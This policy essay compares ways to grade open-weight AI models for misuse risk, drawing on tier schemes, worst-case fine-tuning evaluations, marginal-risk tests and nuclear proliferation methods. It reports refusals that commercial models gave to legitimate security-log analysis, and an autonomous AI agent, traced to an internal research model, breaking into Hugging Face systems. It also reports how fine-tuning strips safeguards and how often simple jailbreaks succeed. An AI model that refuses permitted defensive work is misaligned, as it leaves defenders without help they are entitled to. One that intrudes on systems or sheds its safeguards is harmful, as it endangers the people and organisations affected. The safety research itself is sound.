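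In the three-zone framework, resistance affects the estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer's mitigations. Tse and colleagues argue that this estimate depends largely on whether safety training survives further training, and that it should have a wider uncertainty range for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A green model must be acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, so resistance matters most for models that would be too dangerous without their safeguards. But Tse and colleagues also report that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of modifications. If nearly every model fails, a resistance test cannot distinguish safer releases from more dangerous ones, and the grade depends on what each model can do once its safeguards are removed.

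In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel treat resistance more as something to invest in. They ask developers and funders to support work on safeguards that withstand tampering, and they expect that better ways of tracing models might eventually let developers release more capable ones. They describe the existing techniques as promising but at an early stage.

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, called for resistance testing before every release of frontier weights. Developers would try to remove their own models' safeguards and publish the results. If they succeeded and the model was highly capable, they might have to restrict or cancel the release. The organisation knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind, although OpenAI had come close in 2025 when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful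 uses and published its findings.

The organisation based its call partly on a pilot benchmark of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single text prompt with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. The testers worded every request in three ways, giving a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no particular purpose. About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would have provided. Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% when it was research.

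Only two of the 27 models had their safeguards deliberately removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but two models are too few to show how resistance varies between releases. The pilot does show that ordinary refusals are a poor basis for a grade, since many depended on what the user claimed to want.

The protective techniques themselves have also received grades. In August 2025 researchers on the safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rated the main options for managing open-weight risks. UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes the ratings as the team's "best guesses". They cover three groups of techniques:

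- changes to the model, such as filtering dangerous material out of its training data;
- external tools released with the model, such as content filters, which a user can easily switch off;
- procedures, such as staged release, checks on users' identities, or a decision not to publish the weights.

The team considered two techniques especially important. Filtering the training data reduces the danger of a release because users can extract less harmful knowledge from the model. Full-access audits measure the danger, because auditors who have the weights can test modified versions of the model as well as the original. The team added that future research could change its judgement, and some of the UK AI Security Institute's own later work has complicated it. In October 2026 the institute reported that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but that its effects did not necessarily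 survive fine-tuning.

The ratings could help a developer choose protections, but they do not grade a model. If two developers filtered their data, one thoroughly and one carelessly, an evaluator would have to test both models to find the difference.

### Where the lines fall

None of the three schemes has a complete set of measurable thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* leaves them to AI safety institutes. Tse and colleagues take their red lines and early-warning "yellow lines" from a companion framework for frontier models in general. They argue that capability thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but do not say how much lower. They also recommend a "holistic judgment" across their four factors rather than a test for each, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

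Toh and Jain come closest to using numbers. They note that the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that a 2023 US order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. But they consider computing power a rough guide that becomes less reliable as training grows more efficient. To decide between Tiers 2 and 3, they would rely most on tests for dangerous capabilities, though they set no pass mark for those tests.

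The Generation IV nuclear method sets numerical limits for its example bins, so an analyst who disagrees with the limits can still tell which bin an estimate belongs in. The AI schemes mostly label their tiers without setting such limits.

Graders would also lack evidence about most models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) proposes four criteria for evaluations suited to open-weight releases and reviews how developers evaluated 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. The evaluations met all four criteria for only one family, and met none for most. A family whose evaluations fell short could still be safe, but a regulator that wanted to grade these models today would have to do much of the testing itself.

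Testing every open-weight model for misuse resistance would be expensive, because evaluators have to fine-tune or otherwise modify a model to find out how well it resists tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies computing costs as a particular obstacle to checking thousands of models. A tier system could reduce these costs by exempting weak models, as Tse and colleagues' framework does, but evaluators would still need a cheap way to identify them.

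### Who would assign the grade

In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer does most of the grading, with outside audits for the most capable models. This is quick, and the developer knows its model best, but the developer has a commercial interest in the grade. Toh and Jain consider two alternatives. Legislators could set thresholds, which would carry authority but change slowly. Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes could certify each grade against published tests and the developer's evidence. Toh and Jain prefer certification, with an international standards body to publish the criteria. They acknowledge that their scheme depends on these institutions and on a science of evaluation that is still young.

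Independent experts can disagree too. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, but RAND presented the danger as much more urgent. The National Academies focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, while RAND focused on general language models. A certifying body would have to decide which systems and threats it was grading before it could expect its experts to agree.

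### What developers and governments do now

No government appears to have adopted any of the three schemes. European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but it does not determine who may download a model. The US federal government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

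Some developers have adopted parts of the idea. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines commits itself to safety testing and staged releases. The clearest case is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In the meantime it gave access to selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

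Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of choosing the right channel. It resembles their yellow zone, but Z.AI announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the two weeks Z.AI published all 320 billion parameters under a permissive licence. The delay gave defenders a head start, and Z.AI listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects. Once the weights were public, the restrictions on who could use them no longer had any effect.

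Supporters of tiers reply that even a rough standard would be better than the present arrangement. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) uses OpenAI's gpt-oss as its example. OpenAI tested modified versions, judged that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Both companies may have had good reasons to think their models safe, but nobody outside could check. OpenAI was more careful, but it still relied on its own framework, without external oversight, and compared its model with competitors' models that were also improving.

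The argument for common tests is stronger than the argument for binding grades. If every developer had to run the same evaluations and publish the results, outsiders could compare releases even if they disagreed about where to set the thresholds. But if grades were binding, a badly placed threshold would repeat the same mistake across the whole industry, and nuclear engineers have found that a grade can hide the judgements behind it. A common standard would also need wide support. Toh and Jain concede that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect tiers to slow the spread of frontier models and make it more costly, but not to stop it.

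## The case for assuming the safeguards are gone and grading what remains

Model safeguards fail so often under tampering that a grader could grade only what a model can do without them. Developers can find this out with a worst-case evaluation, in which they modify their own model and test the result to estimate the most harm its release could enable.

A developer can do little to protect weights that other people hold. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make this harder. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Thinking Machines, which publishes open weights, accepts that a developer cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard.

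### Grading the material instead of the fence

Nuclear regulators already do something similar. The IAEA counts separated plutonium as direct-use material however well it is guarded, and better security would not improve its grade in the US categories either. On this view, a model's trained refusals are a form of security, so they should not improve its grade.

The US categories do count the radiation from spent fuel as a barrier, though, because it comes from the material itself and nobody can switch it off. The nearest equivalent for a model would be never having learned dangerous knowledge, which would lower its capability and therefore its grade.

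Capability is also harder to measure than plutonium. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a sample regardless of what result the chemist wants, but a model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities.

### What OpenAI tested

The main example of a worst-case evaluation is the one OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that these figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They therefore trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

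The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They wanted to know whether this attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, a level in the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model rated High could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

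They compared the modified model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The refusals disappeared almost completely, and the model kept its general abilities. On one biology test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the team's 20% estimate for human experts. A grader who tested only the released version would have given it a perfect mark for misuse resistance on that test.

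In biology as a whole, the modified model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests and fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On a set of outside tests, it scored about the same as o3. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. The comparison somewhat overstated its lead, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, and so underestimated what an attacker could get out of the others.

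In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. A later model without those weaknesses might do much better, even if nobody trained it specifically to hack.

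Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a biology test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. The study's chart shows 75.7% for gpt-oss and 76.9% for o3. But Zhang does not mention that this was a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned for biology and given a web browser. The released version, without a browser, scored 68%.

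The study is also inconsistent about which model was ahead, because its text puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point above o3 on the same test. The discrepancy matters little because some of the study's margins of error are several points wide. The fairest reading is that the two models were about equal, both a little below the experts' 80%.

Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, though they did not set out to make that decision themselves. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed their work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also gave weight to marginal risk, or what the release would add to existing dangers.

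### Why outsiders want the weights

OpenAI designed this test, ran it and judged the outcome, but it asked outsiders to comment on the method. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) describes a deliberately narrow assignment. Its reviewers signed a nondisclosure agreement and initially received an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a different model. They could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days.

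METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR had marked six as urgent and considered five of those implemented. The other was to give clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so readers can't tell how close gpt-oss's published scores came to the limit.

The UK AI Security Institute goes further and argues for full-access audits, in which auditors get the weights themselves. Auditors who can only prompt a model learn how the released version behaves, but they cannot assess what it could do once someone modifies it. The institute calls testing modified versions a crucial step before an open-weight release. Attackers will have full access as soon as the weights are public, so auditors limited to prompts have fewer options than the attackers do.

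Full access would also help with the problem of secrecy. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their fine-tuning and kept the modified weights private to avoid instructing attackers. This was sensible, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the study exactly. Auditors with the weights could run their own version of the study and publish only the conclusion.

### Who published a worst-case evaluation in 2026

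In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

Thinking Machines, an American company, has since reported a test of this kind for two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests, then ran its evaluations for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The modified versions provided no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. As described, the test was narrower than OpenAI's because it removed the refusals without also trying to make the models more capable in dangerous fields. The company gives no scores, so readers can't check the comparison.

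The leading Chinese release of the year came with a different kind of evidence. In October, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

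| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of this work frank and unusual for a model launch. However, this was not a worst-case evaluation, because the 81% describes the model as Moonshot released it. The company does not appear to have published a score for a version fine-tuned to hack. An attacker who managed to restore the missing skills might get close to the 90.5% scored by the version trained without the cuts.

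Amazon announced Ergo, an American open-weight model, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) reports that it ranks first among US open-weight models on seven coding benchmarks, and also gives results for science and office work. None of these results is for a version modified to cause harm. Amazon may have tested such a version privately and left the results out, since a launch announcement is mainly meant to attract customers.

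Developers have little reason to publish more. An article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) points out that public leaderboards rank a new model's performance within hours of its release, while developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process as well as voluntary reviews. Classified scores could inform the government but would not help anyone else compare releases.

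### How bad is the worst case?

Despite its name, a worst-case evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can be made to do. It shows what one team got out of the model in the time available, and others may get more later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have fallen short of the maximum. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools were basic, and an attacker might add more knowledge through longer training. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

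This problem gets worse over time because an open-weight model can become more capable after its release, as people find better ways to train it and connect it to better tools, whereas a batch of reactor-grade plutonium will still be reactor-grade next year. The developer also can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly.

Supporters can reply that OpenAI tried much harder than most attackers could. It used its own best training methods, and the other techniques it tried in cybersecurity added no more than four percentage points. This is a good answer for criminals with modest resources, but it is less convincing for a well-funded company or for a government, which is the adversary nuclear engineers have in mind. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, a case OpenAI's study did not cover.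 A grader can allow for such cases by treating the score as a minimum and leaving a margin below the threshold, although the published tests give little indication of how wide that margin should be.

### A threshold that moves

The threshold can also be a problem. If a developer has to show only that its model is no more dangerous than the best one already available, the standard loosens every time somebody releases a better model, which can happen quickly. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 became public on 27 July, according to Forkast, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared less than three months later. Moonshot's figures show that the new model solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on the exploit test but scored below DeepSeek's model, so it would have passed a purely relative standard.

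Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually take open-weight models to High capability or beyond without any single release standing out, and they recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's comparison with o3 was partly an absolute test, because the company had already judged o3 against its definition of High. But outsiders could not check that judgement without the criteria.

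The obvious remedy is a fixed threshold that developers publish in advance. The IAEA's 20% line for enriched uranium does not change when centrifuges improve. METR would ideally like developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It accepts that this is difficult when new tests come along, and suggests regular updates as a compromise, provided the public or outside reviewers see each update before any evaluation that uses it.

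### Credit for protective work

Under a pure capability grade, two equally capable models score the same even if one company spent months teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests and the other did not. This seems unfair, and it could discourage companies from doing that work. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, so refusals probably prevent some casual misuse.

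The objection will become more serious as models improve. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. If grades depended only on capability, more and more models would fail, and developers could prevent this only by making them less capable.

Supporters reasonably answer that the grade should reflect the danger, not the effort. Refusals do little to stop a determined attacker, or anyone who downloads a copy that an attacker has already altered. Protective work that makes the model itself less capable does improve the grade, if the reduction in capability survives fine-tuning. Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's score on the exploit test by 9.5 percentage points, and a worst-case evaluation would show how much of that reduction an attacker could reverse.

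Developers can also publish results for a model with and without its refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Readers can then see how well the refusals work against people who don't modify the weights, and a regulator can still base its decision on the version without refusals.

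## The case for grading what a release adds

A worst-case evaluation measures what someone could make a model do, but the harm from releasing it also depends on what people could do already. A model that finds flaws in software is a serious danger if criminals have nothing like it, but makes little difference if they have already downloaded several equally good ones. Supporters of a marginal-risk test therefore think no model has a fixed grade. They would grade each release by the risk it adds to what is already available at the time.

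OpenAI's gpt-oss was slightly ahead of other open-weight models when it came out in August 2025. If OpenAI had held the same weights back until December 2026, releasing them would have added almost nothing, because much stronger models were free to download by then.

The IAEA classifies nuclear material regardless of what is available elsewhere, so highly enriched uranium counts as direct-use material however much of it other countries own. The Generation IV International Forum, however, has a relative goal for its reactors. Each should be the "least desirable route" to weapons material. A state that could get material more easily from a secret enrichment plant would have little reason to misuse the reactor. A reactor could therefore come closer to the goal without any change to its design if another route became easier. Under the goal, the reactor must also be very unattractive in its own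 right, which limits this loophole.

### From the 2024 definition to the 2026 caveats

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set out the test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the study in which it decided against restricting open weights for the time being. It defined marginal risks as the additional risks that open weights introduce compared with closed models or with other technologies. A risk has to meet three conditions to count:

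- it is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed;
- it is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the weights that people can already download.

The agency included the last condition because a restriction does little once a model is public. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Most people who commented on the approach agreed with it.

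NTIA applied this test in 2024 and judged that no existing model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It considered the marginal risk in cybersecurity unclear, partly because hackers already had free tools and might keep using them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. In the next edition, a year later, Bengio and colleagues were more cautious, presenting marginal risk as one possible approach and warning that it is hard to estimate because a release's effect depends on how and where people use the model afterwards.

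As NTIA pointed out, researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. A worst-case evaluation can supply some of that evidence in advance, but it covers only the model's abilities, so someone still has to find out what likely misusers already have.

### Who gains from a release

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* mathematically models the benefits and drawbacks of release. Withholding an AI model delays only the people who have no other way to get similar capabilities. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use another country's model. The volunteers who maintain a piece of free software probably can't do any of these, so withholding could delay these defenders longer than the attackers.

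Commey considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders. For each group, the main relation is:

capability added = usefulness × (1 − chance of having a substitute)

Usefulness is how much the model would help that group. The chance is the probability that the group would still have an adequate substitute by a chosen date if the developer withheld the model. The group gains nothing from the release if it is certain to have a substitute, and gains the model's full usefulness if it has no prospect of one.

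Knowing which group would find a substitute first is not enough to determine which gains more from a release. In one of Commey's invented examples, adversaries have an 18% chance of finding a substitute within a year and defenders have a 78% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.82 units of capability for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. In another example, adversaries have an 86% chance and defenders 39%, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. Release still adds slightly more for adversaries, 0.68 units compared with 0.61 for defenders.

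Opportunistic adversaries are a particular problem for supporters of release. They usually have few alternatives, so a model that adds nothing to a government's capabilities could add a great deal to a petty criminal's. A single figure for marginal risk would not show this difference.

The relation also leaves out how much good or harm each group would do with its new capability. Commey's full model adds values for this, for the wider benefits of access, and for irreversible losses, then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

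These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, which Commey chose for illustration, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer should measure than for deciding which policy is right.

### What withholding costs legitimate users

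A closed model's safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own internal research models. Hugging Face's security team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

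This is a good example of a downside that a test of dangerous capabilities would miss. But it is only one incident, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work or how long it takes to get an exemption.

A developer could reduce this downside by giving selected defenders the model first. This head start succeeds only if the defenders put their protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. Under Commey's assumptions, a one-year head start would then succeed about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely improve the odds. By the same reasoning, Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 helped only the defenders who could act within two weeks.

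### What a release committee should find out

Commey asks a developer's release committee to collect five kinds of evidence:

- what substitutes each group could get, and how soon;
- what the model can do after someone fine-tunes it for harm;
- who would be able to use the capability only because of the release;
- how much the safeguards would hinder legitimate work;
- how rare but extreme losses might come about.

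The committee would then write a memorandum stating the period it considered, each group's chance of access with and without the release, and the evidence for how well each group could turn access into harm or protection. The memorandum would also list the events that should prompt a review of the decision before the next generation of models. Commey suggests four: a developer in another country publishes new weights, the cost of running models falls substantially, people are seen removing the safeguards, and promised protections fail to appear.

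Cost is on the list because a cheaper model can add risk without adding any new ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hardware requirements can lower the risk. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so many people who could download it could not run it.

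A review is worth more after a decision to withhold, which the developer can still change, than after a release.

Most of the evidence needed to grade what a release adds does not exist yet. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute and how much harm would come from attackers who could not act without a public release. For now, committees would have to estimate these quantities by expert judgement, as nuclear engineers do when they rate barriers.

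### How far open models are behind

The best available evidence about substitutes is the gap between open and closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is longer.

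The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports results that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. In July the UK institute had found a gap of four to seven months on its own tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

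How far open models appear to lag the frontier also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

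For a laboratory at the frontier, the gap roughly limits what withholding the weights can achieve. If open models catch up in three months, keeping the weights private delays most misusers by about three months. For a developer like Moonshot, whose model is already behind the closed ones, the limit is the time until somebody else publishes an equally good open-weight model. Today's closed models also give warning of roughly what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA recommended that the government track the gap as part of deciding when to act.

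But a similar score does not make a closed model a substitute for an open one. A hosted model may refuse a criminal's request, and its developer can close the account. The gap between release dates also differs from the time a particular group needs to find, pay for and learn to use an alternative.

A 2026 case shows how much this matters. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep such capabilities from malicious users because open-weight models had caught up.

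Events over the summer suggest that this was premature. GLM-5.3 appeared in August with strong abilities of the same kind. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the safeguarded Claude models. The paper concludes that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious users, though it could also help defenders. If this is right, withholding Mythos Preview was still useful in June, and GLM-5.3 added a lot of risk even though a closed model had been able to do similar things for months.

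Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has an interest in showing that its own safeguards make a difference. Even so, the size of a marginal risk clearly depends on what the release is compared with. GLM-5.3 added little new capability beyond Mythos Preview, but it may have added a great deal to what an ordinary criminal could use the week before its release.

### When small additions add up

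Wallace and colleagues warn that danger could build up over a series of releases, and their warning applies to this test. If each of ten releases raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a tenth of a percentage point, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by one percentage point. Bengio and colleagues share this concern.

Supporters can reply that refusing the eleventh release would not undo the first ten. If the total risk is already too high, governments need to reduce it in other ways, such as repairing vulnerable software, and blocking a model that adds no risk would only deprive legitimate users of it. The test also doesn't require anyone to accept a dangerous status quo. NTIA says that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, and that governments should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

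Grading a release by what it adds is reasonable for a single developer, which controls only its own releases, but much less so for a regulator that oversees many. If five companies planned to publish similar models in the same month, each could treat the other four as substitutes and report that its own release added nothing. A regulator could avoid this by comparing all five with what was available before any of them came out, and by setting a fixed limit on the total risk.

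## The case against a single grade, from the nuclear record

Tiers, worst-case evaluations and marginal-risk tests measure different things, but in each, somebody grades a model and somebody else acts on the grade. Critics would rather bring specialists together to study each decision separately. Their evidence comes from nuclear policy, where US officials could use either kind of advice and nearly always chose the specialists.

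The main source for this section is the National Research Council's 2013 review of six scoring methods. The review calls them "predefined frameworks" because they assess every fuel cycle against a fixed list of attributes. It contrasts them with "case-by-case" assessments, in which a team of technical and political specialists, often working closely with intelligence agencies, examines one technology in one country or region. Officials use these assessments when they negotiate nuclear cooperation agreements, license exports or plan inspections.

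When the committee asked the two government offices that had requested the review, and many of the officials who briefed it, for examples of a framework playing a part in a decision, it received two.

### How the methods collect judgements

The committee objected to how users of the six methods collected expert judgement, not to expert judgement itself, which case-by-case teams also rely on.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and recording expert judgements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidance on it in 1996. A formal panel usually includes subject specialists, generalists who know the whole field, and "normative" experts trained in probability and decision analysis. A discussion leader has the specialists explain their estimates to one another. This exposes cases where two people have understood a question differently and lets the specialists revise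 their estimates when they hear new facts.

None of the six methods came with an explanation of how its users chose their experts, or any mention of normative experts or generalists. Most also lacked a description of how analysts gathered the experts' views. Texas A&M and the Generation IV International Forum used questionnaires, which the committee considers a poor substitute because the experts don't hear each other's reasons. The forum's working group had warned that informal elicitation often gives "demonstrably biased or otherwise flawed answers". Its 2011 manual added some advice on choosing experts but kept the survey form, so the committee judged the changes insufficient.

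The committee also looked for two kinds of check on the results. Uncertainty analysis estimates how far a result could be wrong, given the doubts behind it. Sensitivity analysis finds out which inputs and assumptions would change the result if they changed, and the committee thought this might matter more than the result itself. It found little of either:

| Method | Uncertainty | Sensitivity analysis |
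|---|---|---|
| Japan Atomic Energy Agency | not reported | some attributes |
| SAPRA (France) | not included | some attributes |
| Texas A&M | measurement error, in one attribute | none in the examples |
| RIPA (Sandia National Laboratories) | not specified | none in the examples |
| Generation IV | acknowledged but not quantified | none in the examples |

TOPS, the sixth method, is no longer in use. If two fuel cycles score 0.6 and 0.7, a reader without these analyses can't tell whether the difference comes from the fuel cycles or would vanish if one expert changed one rating.

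Users could correct most of these faults without abandoning the frameworks. The committee suggested borrowing procedures from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents at nuclear plants. It doubted that the rest of that field's approach would work for proliferation. There is little data on proliferation because it is rare and secret, and a government can change its plans when it meets a barrier.

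### Grades for plants that nobody has built

Better procedures would not solve the problem of grading fuel cycles that don't exist yet. The committee expected countries to deploy them 20 to 30 years after the assessments. Analysts can calculate how quickly the radioactive material will decay, but they have to guess which country will own the plants, how operators will run them, and what inspectors will be able to see. Even a site's layout can greatly affect how easily inspectors could monitor it.

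No one had used any of the six methods to assess a specific country or an existing plant. Some of the methods described a generic state, for example a technically competent member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The committee therefore concluded that the methods measure resistance, not risk, although people often use the terms interchangeably.

An assessment also has what the committee calls a "shelf life". Its conclusions become outdated as engineers settle the design and governments agree on inspections, so analysts have to repeat it. *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology* (2018) describes one example. The forum had published assessments of its six reactor designs in 2011, and by 2018 the designs had changed enough for it to start reassessing them. In the first round, there was so little detail that analysts could manage only a high-level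 evaluation, but designers could still easily act on it. By the second round, analysts had more detail, but designers had less freedom to make changes.

An early grade is vague, but waiting for a definitive one reduces its influence on the design.

### How much of a score is opinion

The committee's broadest complaint was that a score looks more objective than it is. When analysts combine their opinions into a word or number, the result can look like the output of a simulation, which the committee says it is not.

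William Charlton of Texas A&M, which developed one of the single-number methods, made a similar point at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011). He said that a single figure is clearer for a decision-maker but loses information, and that numbers can mislead because they inevitably contain subjective judgements that the reader can't see.

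Some parts of an assessment are objective. At the same workshop, Bartley Ebbinghaus of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained that estimates of a material's attractiveness are reproducible because they are based on its physical properties. He added that how attractive a material has to be depends on what the adversary wants. If analysts combine such an estimate with a dozen opinions, the total can look as objective as the estimate.

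Cleary and colleagues tried in 2007 to find out how much of an assessment depends on judgement. Their institutions had all helped to develop such methods, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. They drew up a list of inputs, the basic facts about a nuclear system that an assessor could feed into any of the methods, and tried it on two invented scenarios. In one, a state took declared material. In the other, it misused a declared plant. For each scenario they examined a single stage and asked four questions:

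- Could an assessor attach a number to each input?
- Did the list cover everything relevant?
- Which inputs required subjective judgement?
- Did any of the inputs overlap?

In the diversion scenario, 44% of the inputs were objective quantities, such as the mass of the material. The rest were split equally between numbers that depend on judgement, such as how many people a task would need, and objective facts described in words, such as whether a material is solid or liquid. No input was both subjective and impossible to express as a number.

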